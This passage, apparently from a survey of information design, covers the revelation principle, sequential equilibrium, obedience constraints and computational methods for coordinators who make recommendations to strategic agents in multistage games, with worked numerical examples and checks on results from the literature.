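| −1 | −1 | 0.784 | 0.700 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The fine does make one difference, which is that it gives her a strict reason to be honest when her signal is +1, because lying and then obeying would lower her payoff by 0.048. Without the fine, she can lie, ignore the recommendation and choose +1 without lowering her payoff. She is then indifferent between honesty and lying, so the equilibrium relies on another tie being broken in the coordinator's favour.

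### When lying and disobeying pay only together

In other games, a player may gain from lying and disobeying together even though neither would pay on its own. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, give an example in which a first mover chooses T or B, and a second mover then chooses L or R without seeing that choice:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

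Left to themselves, the two players choose B and R, and each gets 1. Suppose a coordinator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend T or B to the first mover, then recommends L to the second mover if the first mover obeyed and R if she didn't. If the coordinator can see the first mover's action, both players obey. The first mover gets 2 from T and 3 from B, or 2.5 on average. The second mover, on hearing L, thinks T and B equally likely and expects 1 from either action. No information could give the first mover more than 2.5 on average, because the second mover can always get 1 by choosing R.

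If the coordinator has to ask the first mover what she did, the scheme fails. When he has recommended T, her options are:

| She plays | She reports | Second mover plays | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | L | 2 |
| B | B | R | 1 |
| T | B | R | 0 |
| B | T | L | 3 |

The agent loses 1 if she reports honestly but disobeys, and 2 if she lies but obeys, but she gains 1 if she both lies and disobeys. Makris and Renou (2021) show in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, an earlier version of the article, that B and R is the only possible outcome when the coordinator depends on her reports.

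This problem cannot arise in the learning game, where it is enough to check lying and disobedience separately. After a lie, an agent can do one of three things:

- She can obey, which the truth-telling constraint already covers.
- She can choose a fixed action, which she could equally have done after an honest report.
- She can do the opposite of what the coordinator recommends. Suppose her signal is +1, she reports −1, and he recommends +1. An honest agent with a signal of −1 would be willing to obey. With a signal of +1 she has even more reason to choose +1, so doing the opposite is worse than always choosing +1.

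### Why honesty and obedience lose nothing

So far the coordinator has asked only for signals and replied only with recommended actions. He could instead hold long conversations, ask for opinions, or send coded hints. The revelation principle lets economists ignore these alternatives. If players can reach an outcome in equilibrium with some system of communication, they can also reach it in an equilibrium where they report honestly and obey recommended actions.

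Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, trace the revelation principle through the 1970s to Myerson's 1982 version. That version covers games with a single round of play in which agents have private information and take actions the coordinator can't control. Françoise Forges extended it in 1986 to games with several stages, for Nash equilibrium.

The proof is easiest to follow if we imagine that each player has an assistant. Take any equilibrium with any system of communication. Each player tells her assistant what she has seen and done. The assistant sends the coordinator the messages her equilibrium strategy prescribes, interprets his replies, and tells her which action to take. She cannot gain by lying to the assistant or disobeying it, because it carries out a strategy that was already best for her.

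If we merge the assistants with the coordinator, each player reports what she knows to this larger coordinator and gets back an action. She can no longer instruct her assistant to use another strategy, so she has fewer ways to deviate. None of the original deviations helped her, so honesty and obedience are still best.

This argument reproduces what happens on path, which is all that Nash equilibrium requires. Sequential equilibrium also requires players to hold suitable beliefs off path, and those beliefs can depend on messages that nobody expects the coordinator to send. The merger can remove such messages, and with them the beliefs that made a threat credible.

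### A punishment that needs one more message

Sugaya and Wolitzky show how this can happen in a game with a player, an inspector and a coordinator:

1. The player chooses A, B or C. Choosing C costs her 3.
2. She sees the result of a fair coin toss, which nobody else sees. The coordinator then chooses A or B.
3. The coordinator and the inspector learn only whether the two choices differ. If they do, the player gains 1.
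4. The inspector decides whether to punish the player, which costs her 1. Punishing also costs the inspector 1, unless she chose C and the coin came up heads, in which case it costs him nothing.

The coordinator wants his choice to match the player's, with A and B equally likely and no punishment carried out. He can tell her A or B at random, choose the same himself, and tell the inspector to punish her if the choices differ. The player gets 0 if she obeys. If she chooses the other option, she gains 1 from the mismatch but loses 1 from the punishment, so she has no reason to switch.

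That is a Nash equilibrium. But in a sequential equilibrium, punishing must be a best choice for the inspector, so he has to be certain that the player chose C and the coin came up heads.

If reports are honest and recommendations are obeyed, the inspector cannot be induced to punish. The coordinator can never recommend C, even by mistake, because the player would not obey. If she chooses C, it is therefore her own mistake after the coordinator recommended A or B. She will then report whichever coin toss makes punishment less likely, so she reports honestly only if punishment is equally likely after heads and after tails. An inspector who is told to punish must therefore think that tails is at least as likely as C with heads. Punishing would lower his expected payoff by at least 1/2, so he refuses, and the player can switch without being punished.

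The remedy is an extra message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass". With it, the coordinator tells the player that he will almost certainly ignore her reports and recommend no punishment, so she has nothing to lose by being honest. He never sends a free pass in equilibrium, but the inspector can believe that he sent one by mistake.

Suppose the coordinator sends a free pass by mistake with probability 1/k. After receiving one, the player chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k. If she then honestly reports C and heads, the coordinator recommends punishment by mistake with probability 1/k. Including the coin toss, this sequence has probability 1/(2k³). The other explanation for a recommendation to punish is that the player disobeyed an ordinary recommendation. Suppose she makes each such mistake with probability 1/k⁴, which gives a total of about 2/k⁴. The inspector then assigns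 probability 0.97 to C and heads when k = 100, and 0.997 when k = 1,000. In the limit, as mistakes vanish, he is certain of C and heads and is willing to punish.

In this game, the coordinator could use a recommendation of C as the free pass, since that recommendation has no other use. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that he sometimes needs to recommend C with the intention that it be played. In that version, he needs a separate message for the free pass.

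### Which actions a coordinator can recommend

The inspector's punishment is credible because at least one belief could justify it. Sugaya and Wolitzky use an idea from Myerson's 1986 article to define which actions can be justified this way. Roughly, an action is *codominated* if no belief that fits the player's own information could make it worth taking, assuming nobody will take codominated actions later.

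Actions that the coordinator might recommend at various points are all codominated if, whenever he might recommend one of them now but none of them later, at least one player would gain by disobeying a recommendation to take one of these actions. One can find codominated actions by working backwards from the last period.

A strictly dominated action, which is worse than some other action whatever happens, is always codominated. C is strictly dominated in the inspector's game, so the coordinator cannot recommend it. Punishing after the choices match is also codominated. The coordinator never chooses C, so a match means that the player didn't either, and punishing would cost the inspector 1 for certain. If the choices differ, the player might have chosen C and the coin might have come up heads, so punishing is not codominated.

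An action can be codominated without being dominated. Suppose Ann would take action a only if Bob were also taking action b, and b is dominated for Bob. Bob would disobey a recommendation of b, so the coordinator cannot recommend b if both agents are to obey. Ann would then disobey a recommendation of a, because Bob would not be taking b. Both actions are therefore codominated, but a is not dominated, because it would be a good choice for Ann if Bob took b.

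Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem uses this idea to repair the revelation principle. Players can reach an outcome in a sequential equilibrium with some communication system exactly when they can reach it in an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium that never uses codominated actions, on or off path. One can find all such outcomes by deleting the codominated actions and checking the ordinary honesty and obedience constraints in what remains. Implementing an outcome may require a free pass, but one extra message per player in each period is always enough.

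### Where the original principle still holds

The failure requires a fairly complicated game. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, for sequential equilibrium, the revelation principle still holds in several important classes:

| Class of game | Why honesty and obedience are enough |
|---|---|
| No player can be certain that another has deviated | Off path, a player is always reacting to her own deviation |
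| One agent | There are no other agents whose deviations could surprise her |
| Social learning: each player acts once, and her payoff depends only on the state and her own action | Changing one player's off-path choice doesn't affect anyone else's incentives |
| Pure adverse selection: players report information and the coordinator makes all the decisions | There are no recommendations to disobey |
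| Pure moral hazard: payoffs add up across periods, and private signals don't affect them | The coordinator doesn't need to ask about the past to justify a recommendation |

In all but the last class, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. The two-state game has one agent, so it belongs to the second class. The learning game belongs to the third if it has finitely many agents and we consider only what happens after they have joined. In both games, the result applies once the coordinator has announced f, so it doesn't settle how agents would react to a different announcement.

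Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that researchers who study multistage mechanisms often cite Myerson's 1986 article and then consider only honest and obedient equilibria, without quite claiming that this restriction loses no generality. The results above justify that claim for the classes they cover.

The principle also holds in every finite multistage game for a more permissive concept, *conditional-probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Like Battigalli's condition, this concept requires everyone's beliefs to come from one conditional-probability system, but it doesn't require separate mistakes to be independent. The inspector can then believe that the player's mistaken choice of C coincided with a mistake by the coordinator, who switched to a rule that punishes only C with heads, even though neither could have known about the other's mistake. Because this concept allows players to signal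 what they don't know, the coordinator needs no special exemption.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the permissive concept and sequential equilibrium allow the same outcomes once the coordinator can choose how to communicate. The same is therefore true of any definition between them, including one based on Battigalli's independence condition. Disputes about off-path beliefs thus matter much less when a coordinator can talk to everyone privately, because he can use his messages to create the correlations that a stricter definition would otherwise forbid. Without him, the definitions still allow different outcomes, as in the painting example.

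### Can the coordinator make mistakes?

The inspector's belief depends on the coordinator having sent a free pass by accident. If the coordinator is a computer program that never errs, the inspector knows there was no free pass. He must then blame the player alone, for whom heads and tails are equally likely, so he won't punish.

Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore treat the coordinator like any other player, who can make mistakes, and say that their main results fail without this assumption. The assumption is awkward for a coordinator defined by his commitment to a public rule, because a mistake means departing from that rule. The more reliable he is, the harder it is for players to blame him for a surprise.

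The assumption that the coordinator can make mistakes makes no difference in the two running examples. The results for one agent and for social learning hold without it. Under pure adverse selection, a coordinator who never makes mistakes can still get arbitrarily close to the same outcomes.

### Agents with information nobody has modelled

Agents may know things that the coordinator, or an economist studying them, has not accounted for. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris showed in 2016 how to predict behaviour in one-stage games without specifying this extra information. Makris and Renou extend this method to games with several stages.

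The theorem concerns an all-knowing coordinator who sees the state and everything players have seen or done, and who recommends an action at every point. The outcomes he could achieve with recommendations that players obey are exactly those that could arise in equilibrium under some form of extra information. The proof adds a dummy player who sees everything and has no stake in the game. She reports to an ordinary coordinator, who passes on the extra information as messages, and the result then follows from the usual revelation principle. The 2021 version of the paper proves the same equivalence for weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium and for the conditional-probability version.

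In the two-state game, let x and y now be the probabilities that the agent takes action 1 in states 1 and 0, whatever information she has and whoever provided it. The theorem implies that these probabilities satisfy the obedience inequalities, which reduce to y ≤ x/2. An economist who knows only the prior and the payoffs can therefore conclude that the agent takes action 1 at most 3/4 of the time, and at most half as often in state 0 as in state 1.

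Whether she obeys a given rule still depends on what else she knows. Suppose the coordinator uses his best test, and she also has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time. A recommendation of 1 raises her belief in state 1 to 2/3, but a clue pointing to state 0 lowers it to 0.57, so she refuses to follow the recommendation. A coordinator who suspects that she has other sources needs a more accurate test.

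The method also requires the order of moves to be fixed. In the game with T and B, information about the first mover's action makes an average payoff of 2.5 possible. If the second mover went first, he could not learn what she was going to do, and B and R would be the only outcome. Extra information can only tell players about what has already happened, and it cannot change the odds of later events.

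### Obeying when others might not

The obedience inequality assumes that every other agent obeys. When an agent's best action depends on what others do, there may be a second equilibrium in which nobody obeys.

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) gives an example with three agents. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 2 but raises it by 1, plus 1.5 times the share of the other two who also cooperate. If the coordinator tells everyone to cooperate and the others obey, she gains 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 by obeying too. But if she expects the others to refuse, cooperating would lower her payoff by 1. So universal obedience and universal refusal are both equilibria.

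To guard against refusal, Farhadi and Chli use a stricter test called *sequential obedience*. The coordinator invites agents to cooperate in some order, which may be random. Each must be willing to accept if she expects only those invited before her to accept. Let γ be an order, f(γ | w) the probability that the coordinator uses it in state w, and G(γ, w) her gain from cooperating if only her predecessors do. The requirement is

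Σ_w π(w) Σ_γ f(γ | w) G(γ, w) ≥ 0,

where the second sum covers only orders that include her. Agents left out of the order must also prefer not to cooperate. Both conditions are again linear in f.

In the example, the first agent would lose 1, the second would lose 0.25 and the third would gain 0.5. A fixed order fails because the first agent refuses, and a random order fails because the average payoff is −0.25.

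A coordinator who knows more than the agents can do better. In Farhadi and Chli's vaccination example, three people decide whether to be vaccinated, again at a cost of 2. The benefit depends on which of two equally likely states has occurred:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if nobody else is vaccinated | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Extra benefit if both others are | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Social welfare if everyone is | 12 | 6 |

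If the coordinator always recommends vaccination and everyone obeys, expected welfare is 9. But if each person expects the others to refuse, vaccination is worth −0.3 to her on average, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, with welfare 0. The best policy that passes the stricter test recommends vaccination to everyone in the good state, and with probability 0.684 in the bad one. With a random order, the average gain from vaccination is 0.65 in the good state and −0.95 in the bad one, and 0.65 − 0.684 × 0.95 ≈ 0. Expected welfare under this policy is 8.05, so guarding against pessimistic expectations lowers it by about a tenth from the optimistic figure of 9.

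Farhadi and Chli point out that a public announcement would not achieve this. It would raise the probability of the good state to only 0.595, and a person who expected everyone else to refuse would still lose 0.167 by accepting. But a bare private invitation has the same weakness, because the coordinator invites either everyone or no one. Anyone invited knows that the others were too, and is in the same position as after a public announcement.

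The coordinator can solve this by numbering the invitations, starting from a random number that he keeps secret. He uses the lowest numbers only in the good state, so people who receive them know that vaccination is better for them whatever others do. People with slightly higher numbers can then expect those with lower numbers to accept, which gives them reason to accept too, and the same reasoning extends to each higher number. If he also recommends vaccination in the bad state with probability slightly below 0.684, everyone strictly prefers to accept.

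In the learning game, nobody's payoff depends on other agents' actions, so this kind of pessimism does no harm, but pessimism about their honesty does. Under "no switch if indifferent", suppose the fifth agent thinks that the third and fourth agents, who are indifferent about what they report, always report −1. After four +1 actions, she would expect the coordinator's count to be 0 and to include only two real signals, both +1. If she honestly reported −1, he would recommend −1, which she would think right with probability only 0.3, so she would disobey unless there were a fine.

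### Do people follow recommendations?

Experiments suggest that doubts about others are an obstacle to obedience. Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma gave subjects private recommendations in a game of chicken (hawk–dove) in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007). John Duffy and Nick Feltovich did the same in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010).

Suppose two players each choose to yield or to dare. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A coordinator picks one of three options with equal probability: tell both to yield, tell only the first to dare, or tell only the second to dare. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. If the other obeys, yielding gives her an average of 4 and daring 3.5, so she should obey too. Each player then averages 5,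 compared with 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise independently.

A player told to yield should do so only if she thinks the other player will dare with probability at least 1/3. If she expects players to follow a recommendation to dare only 60 per cent of the time, that probability is 0.3, so she should dare.

Cason and Sharma found that subjects were reluctant to follow some recommendations, even though following them was an equilibrium. Subjects did follow the recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed. This could have been because people feel differently about taking money from a robot, but subjects still followed the recommendations in another treatment where a human subject received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that the earlier failures came from uncertainty about what others would do, not from concern for others' payoffs.

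Duffy and Feltovich tested four kinds of recommendations. The first was an equilibrium with higher payoffs than players could otherwise expect, the second was an equilibrium with lower payoffs than any Nash equilibrium, and the third mixed ordinary Nash equilibria. The fourth would have given high payoffs if followed but was not an equilibrium, since a player who expected the other to obey would sometimes gain by disobeying. Without recommendations, subjects behaved much as the randomised Nash equilibrium predicts. With them, subjects followed the advice only if it was an equilibrium and gave higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria available without it. Satisfying the obedience inequality was therefore necessary but not sufficient for obedience in these experiments.

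## Computing an equilibrium, and what the coordinator gains

We can check how agents will respond to a given mechanism by taking them one at a time, as we did with the fifth agent. Finding the best mechanism is much harder, because the coordinator has to compare all the mechanisms, and each one gives the agents different beliefs.

### The coordinator's problem

In Wei and Anastasopoulos's formulation of the learning game, the coordinator maximises his expected discounted fees subject to four constraints that must hold after every public record. These constraints apply to the agents' reports, the fees, the actions of agents who stay out, and beliefs.

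The maximisation makes the coordinator's choice sequentially rational, and the constraints on reports, fees and actions do the same for the agents' choices. The constraint on beliefs covers the other two requirements by making beliefs follow Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path and the assumptions about refusals off it.

The coordinator could not solve this problem by trying every mechanism. His rule for agent t needs a probability of recommending +1 for every combination of public record and sequence of reports. Even if everyone joins, there can be 2ᵗ⁻¹ records of earlier actions and 2ᵗ sequences of reports, including agent t's own. For the tenth agent alone, that makes 524,288 probabilities.

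The coordinator also can't choose these probabilities separately, because his rule for one agent affects what later agents believe. Working backwards from the last agent doesn't help yet, because her beliefs depend on earlier rules he hasn't chosen.

### Making the public belief the starting point

Engineers face a similar difficulty when they design teams whose members have different information. Tang and colleagues address it with an imaginary planner who knows only what all the members know. Each member's action should depend on her private information, which the planner can't see, so he gives her a *partial strategy*, a rule for turning that information into an action.

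Wei and Anastasopoulos apply this idea to the coordinator himself. We can picture him as a planner who sees only the public record, with a clerk who reads the confidential reports. Before each agent reports, the planner gives the clerk a table, θ, that lists a recommendation, or the odds of each recommendation, for every possible sequence of reports. The clerk looks up the actual sequence and passes on the resulting recommendation. Choosing f is equivalent to choosing which table to use after each public record.

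The advantage is that observers need to know only the current table to update their beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob have both chosen +1. The count is 2 if Bob's table said "recommend whatever he reports", and 2 or 0 if it said "recommend +1 regardless". Observers can work this out without knowing which table the planner would have used if Ann had chosen −1.

The problem is now a *Markov decision process*, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes the current state, takes an action and collects a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Here the state is the public belief about the reports, not the hidden W. The action is the table θ, and the reward is the fee. Theorem 1 proves that the problem has this form and that its best solution also solves the original problem.

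The coordinator can now work backwards. For each public belief the last agent might face, he finds the best table for her. He then does the same for the agent before her, taking into account how each table would affect the last agent's fee, and so on back to the first agent. But the tables are still very large. The tenth agent's table has 1,024 entries, and the public belief before she arrives covers 512 sequences of reports.

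### Replacing the reports with their count

The signal count contains everything the reports reveal about W. If the coordinator could forget the rest without loss, the tenth agent's table would need only 20 entries, for ten possible counts and two possible reports. But the coordinator might earn more by treating two sequences with the same count differently.

Theorem 2 proves that he can't. For example, suppose the fifth agent has seen four +1 actions under "no switch if indifferent", with p = 0.3. The count is 2 if the reports were +1, +1, +1, −1 or +1, +1, −1, +1, each with probability 0.21. Suppose also that when she reports −1, the coordinator would recommend −1 after one sequence and +1 after the other. He could instead toss a fair coin in that case after either sequence.

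The agent would not notice the difference, because she can't see the earlier reports. Both sequences are equally good evidence about W, so the change affects neither her chance of being right if she reports truthfully nor her chance if she lies. She is therefore still willing to report truthfully and pays the same fee. Each action is as likely as before and leaves observers with the same beliefs about the new count, so the coordinator's prospects with later agents are also unchanged.

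If the sequences are not equally likely, he weights them by their probabilities. For count n and report y, the averaged table is

θ̃(a | n, y) = Σ π(m) θ(a | m, y) / Σ π(m),

where π(m) is the public probability of earlier reports m and both sums run over the sequences with count n. The proof starts with the last agent and makes this replacement for each agent in turn.

Theorem 3 extends the result to infinitely many agents when the coordinator discounts later fees. He can then use a single rule for choosing tables, which depends on the public belief about the count but not on the date. If V(η) is the most he can expect to earn from belief η onwards, it satisfies

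V(η) = max over θ̃ of { fee(η, θ̃) + δ E[V(η′)] },

where η′ is the belief after the next action. (The published equation leaves out δ.)

Such shortcuts can fail in other games. Tang and colleagues show that when several players care about the future and condition on a summary of the history, there may be no equilibrium, because they may need the full history to fine-tune their responses to each other. This problem does not arise in the learning game, since only the coordinator cares about the future and he has already committed.

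Even the simplified problem is hard to solve, because V must be computed for every possible belief about the count. With ten agents, Wei and Anastasopoulos allow for 21 counts, from −10 to 10, so a belief consists of 21 probabilities and a table consists of 42. They consider the calculation prohibitive for more than a small number of agents, and look for a good mechanism instead of the best one.

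### "No switch if indifferent"

Their mechanism is the one we used for the fifth agent. The coordinator switches between two tables. He recommends whatever an agent reports while the public odds on state +1 are between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, and follows the count outside that range. The mechanism's name refers to a count of zero, when he repeats his last recommendation.

Theorem 4 proves four properties:

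1. Agents are willing to join and report truthfully, and no fee is negative.
2. On average, every agent is at least as well off after paying her fee as she would be in a game without a coordinator.
3. The agents' total discounted welfare after fees is strictly higher than without him.
4. His expected revenue is strictly positive.

The guarantee to each agent is stronger than the participation constraint, which compares joining only with staying out while the coordinator continues to advise others. It holds because an agent who stays out can still learn from the actions of those who joined. Until the point where the first cascade would have begun without the coordinator, the public record is the same with or without him. After that point, agents without a coordinator would all repeat one action, so the agent who stays out can always work out what the record would have been. She therefore knows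 at least as much as she would have known without the coordinator.

The positive revenue and the gain in total welfare follow from earlier cases. The fifth agent pays a positive fee after four +1 actions, and if she then chooses −1, the sixth agent avoids a cascade she would otherwise have joined.

### How much everyone gains

Wei and Anastasopoulos calculate the gains for a discount factor of 0.9 and many values of p. At p = 0.37, where the gains are close to their highest, welfare before fees (gross) rises by 7.60 per cent and welfare after fees (net) by 7.02 per cent. The coordinator's profit equals 0.58 per cent of what welfare would be without him.

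We can check the gross figure from their closed formulas. Write S for √(1 − 4δ²p(1 − p)). The agents' expected discounted welfare is

- with the coordinator: (1 − p) / [(1 − δ)(1 + S)] × [1 + (1 − 2δ²p)/S];
- without him: (1 − p)(1 − δ²p) / [(1 − δ)(1 − 2δ²p(1 − p))].

With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.37, S is 0.495 and the two totals are 7.628 and 7.089. Their ratio is 1.076, as published.

The profit takes more work, because the published equations for it contain an omission. Let R₀, R₁ and R₂ be the fees the coordinator can expect in future, suitably discounted, when everyone knows that the count is 0, 1 or 2 in either direction. Let R₃, R₄ and so on be the same quantity after one, two or more further actions in the direction of a count of 2. A run can end only when k is even and at least 4. For those values of k, let zₖ be the probability that the count is 0. Then

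Rₖ = (½ − p)zₖ + δ[½zₖR₁ + (1 − ½zₖ)Rₖ₊₁].

The first term is the current agent's fee, and the rest covers what happens if she breaks the run or continues it. The published version leaves out the fee, although the same appendix gives a formula for it. Every R would then be zero. Restoring the fee gives R₀ = 0.0413, which is 0.58 per cent of 7.089, so the published profit is correct. Subtracting that profit from the gross gain gives the published net gain.

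The same calculation for other values of p gives the following results. The averages give earlier agents more weight, in line with the discounting.

| Chance that a signal is wrong | Average chance of being right, without coordinator | With coordinator | Gross gain | Profit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.968 | 0.975 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.803 | 0.854 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
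| 0.37 | 0.709 | 0.763 | 7.6% | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| 0.45 | 0.583 | 0.612 | 4.9% | 0.4% | 4.6% |

When signals are very accurate, agents make few mistakes that the coordinator could prevent, and he needs a great many signals to learn much if each one is nearly worthless.

The gain from the coordinator also depends on the discount factor δ. The first four agents do no better with the coordinator than without him, and they carry 34 per cent of the total weight when δ = 0.9. As δ approaches 1, the average chance of being right at p = 0.37 approaches 1 with the coordinator and 0.744 without him, a relative gain of 34 per cent.

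No mechanism could achieve a higher gross gain, because every recommendation is the best one given all the signals so far. Agents do as well as they would if every signal were public. But at p = 0.37 the coordinator collects only about 8 per cent of the gain, because his clients' actions are public. Other agents can learn from those actions without paying, so he can charge only for what they couldn't work out themselves.

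### A more profitable rule

We already know this mechanism isn't the coordinator's best choice. Comparing it with the rule that follows the count from the start shows how much he gives up. Both rules always recommend a best action given the count, so gross welfare is the same, but the second rule reveals less to the public.

Under that rule, an agent who stayed out could do no better than copy the last action, because the public evidence for it is always at least as strong as her own signal. Her average fee is therefore the difference between her chance of being right and her predecessor's. If gₜ is agent t's chance of being right, the coordinator earns

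Σ δᵗ⁻¹(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹gₜ − g₁,

where the sum on the left starts with the second agent and the sum on the right with the first. With p = 0.37 and δ = 0.9, that is 0.1 × 7.628 − 0.63 = 0.133, or 1.87 per cent of welfare without him. This is more than three times his profit under "no switch if indifferent". The agents' net gain falls from 7.0 to 5.7 per cent.

With only three agents, following the count is the best the coordinator can do. Seeing all three signals would be worth no more to Carol than the fee she already pays under that rule, and Bob won't pay anything because two signals are no better than one. For longer games, the best mechanism is unknown, and the coordinator might earn more by hiding still more from the public.

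### Linear programs for recommendations

Other methods find equilibria in games where agents act repeatedly. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) studies a coordinator who advises two agents over a fixed number of periods. Everyone sees the current state and all past actions and recommendations, so the only private information is each agent's current recommendation. The coordinator charges no fees and can't fine agents for disobeying.

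The method needs a list of states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and everyone's rewards. It then works backwards:

1. For each state in the last period, find the probabilities of each pair of recommendations that maximise the coordinator's expected reward, subject to the obedience inequality for both agents.
2. Record what the coordinator and each agent can expect from that state.
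3. Move back one period, add these future payoffs to the current rewards, and repeat.

Each calculation is a *linear program* (its objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns), which computers can solve quickly. Solving all periods at once would be harder because it would require multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown future payoffs.

Sun and Nayyar tested the method on two devices that share a communication channel for ten periods. Each device can store up to three packets of data and chooses how many to send. If together they send more than the channel can carry, nothing gets through and everyone pays a penalty of 0.1. The coordinator cares about fairness as well as traffic. With 16 states and ten periods, the method requires 160 small linear programs. For a capacity of three packets, the total payoffs were:

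| | Coordinator | Each device |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator controls the devices | 44.83 | 8.01 |
| He controls them but must give each the same total as under recommendations | 43.55 | 8.67 |
| He makes recommendations that they obey at every history | 43.33 | 8.67 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.5 per cent, which is the loss from making obedience worthwhile at every history instead of just guaranteeing each device a total payoff.

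When both devices have two packets waiting, the coordinator would like each to send one. But a device that expects the other to send one gains by sending two. The coordinator therefore sometimes recommends that one device send two and the other send one. A device told to send one can't tell whether the other was told to send one or two. If it sent two anyway in the last period, it would gain 1 if the other sent one, but lose 1.1 if the other sent two. The probability of these unequal recommendations rises from 0.02 in the first period to 0.64 as the game goes on.

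When there is capacity for only one packet, the coordinator sometimes recommends that both devices send one, although he knows that neither packet will get through. He would prefer that neither device send anything, but each would then gain by sending a packet.

The method enforces sequential rationality at every public history, including those that follow disobedience. An agent needs a belief only about the other agent's current recommendation, and it derives that belief from the coordinator's rule by Bayesian updating. Even off path, agents don't have to form beliefs about the past, because everyone has seen it. Because the method relies on this shared history, it doesn't apply to the learning game, where reports are private. It also requires the game to end after a known number of periods.

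The method does not always find the coordinator's best rule when rules may use the full history, although Sun and Nayyar state that it does. A small game with two periods is a counterexample. In the first period, an agent either works or rests. Working lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the coordinator's by 3. In the second, she and another agent each choose A or B. Each agent gets 2 if both choose A, 0 if both choose B, and −1 if they choose differently. The coordinator gets 2 if both choose A and 0 otherwise.

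Under this method, the coordinator recommends A to both agents in the second period whatever happened before, because that is then best for him. The first agent therefore has no reason to work, and the coordinator gets 2. But he could commit to recommending B to both agents if she rests. They would obey, since each wants to match the other. She would then get −1 + 2 = 1 from working and 0 from resting, so she would work and the coordinator would get 5.

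The proof assumes that if a rival rule satisfies the obedience constraints with its own future payoffs, it also satisfies them with the payoffs from the method's rule, but this is false in the example. The method finds the best rule for a coordinator who can't commit to later recommendations that he would then want to change. The backward calculation in the learning game doesn't have this problem, because an agent who has left no longer cares what the coordinator recommends.

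### Learning an equilibrium by reducing regret

Konicki and colleagues designed an algorithm for finite two-player games with hidden information, including games with chance moves. It looks for an equilibrium by repeated play, adapting *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a standard method for solving games such as poker. A player's *regret* for an action at a given information set is how much better she would have done, on average over the rounds so far, by taking that action there.

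The algorithm starts with every action equally likely and each player's belief spread evenly over the histories in each information set. Each round then has three steps:

1. Calculate the expected payoff of each action at each information set, given the current strategies and beliefs, and update the regrets.
2. Choose new strategies in which each action's probability is proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret.
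3. Recalculate the beliefs from the new strategies.

After the last round, the algorithm averages the strategies from all rounds and calculates the beliefs that go with them.

The standard method gives less weight to regret at information sets that the other player and chance rarely reach, so empty threats can survive. In the first wrapped-book game, if the giver never makes an offer, the method gives no weight to the recipient's regret for planning to refuse one. Konicki and colleagues weight the histories within an information set by the player's beliefs, so her regret for a bad plan counts just as much if she never has to carry it out. This enforces the first requirement, though only approximately after any finite number of rounds.

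The algorithm enforces the second requirement by applying Bayes' rule wherever the current strategies lead. For the third, it ranks histories by plausibility, as Bonanno does, and divides the player's belief equally among the most plausible ones. This equal division can distort known odds. Suppose that in the two-state game the coordinator isn't currently using his best test. If he switched to it and the test recommended action 1, the histories with state 1 and state 0 would be equally plausible, because chance moves don't lower plausibility. The algorithm would therefore give each state probability 1/2, and the agent would refuse. If she instead applied Bayes' rule from even odds, she would give state 1 probability 2/3 and could obey.

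The theoretical guarantee covers only *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, regret at any information set with |A| actions is at most Δ|A|/√T after T rounds, where Δ is the range of possible payoffs. With a payoff range of 10 and four actions, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.01 would take 16 million rounds. The proof also relies on the averaged strategies having no more regret than the players had on average during the rounds. This doesn't follow automatically, because both players' strategies and beliefs keep changing.

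In practice the algorithm was much faster than the bound suggests, even in games that were not zero-sum. Konicki and colleagues tested it on about 2,000 games based on the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. They measured the largest regret at any information set and averaged it over the games:

| Rounds | Smaller games | Larger games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
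| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

Most of the improvement came early, and running ten times as many rounds reduced regret by less than a third. Running times were usually longer than for the standard method but of the same order of magnitude.

The researchers also used the algorithm to build simplified models of games too large to solve directly. At each stage, they solved the current model, looked for better responses in the full game, and added those to the model. In a Goofspiel-like game, solving for perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly produced better models than solving for Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game, neither was clearly better. The likely reason is that the bargainers could reveal their private information, after which most information sets contained only one history and beliefs no longer mattered.

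A coordinator would need to change this algorithm before using it to choose his mechanism. The learning game has too many players, and the two-state game would need a finite list of tests. The algorithm also searches for any equilibrium, whereas he wants the one that gives him the highest payoff.
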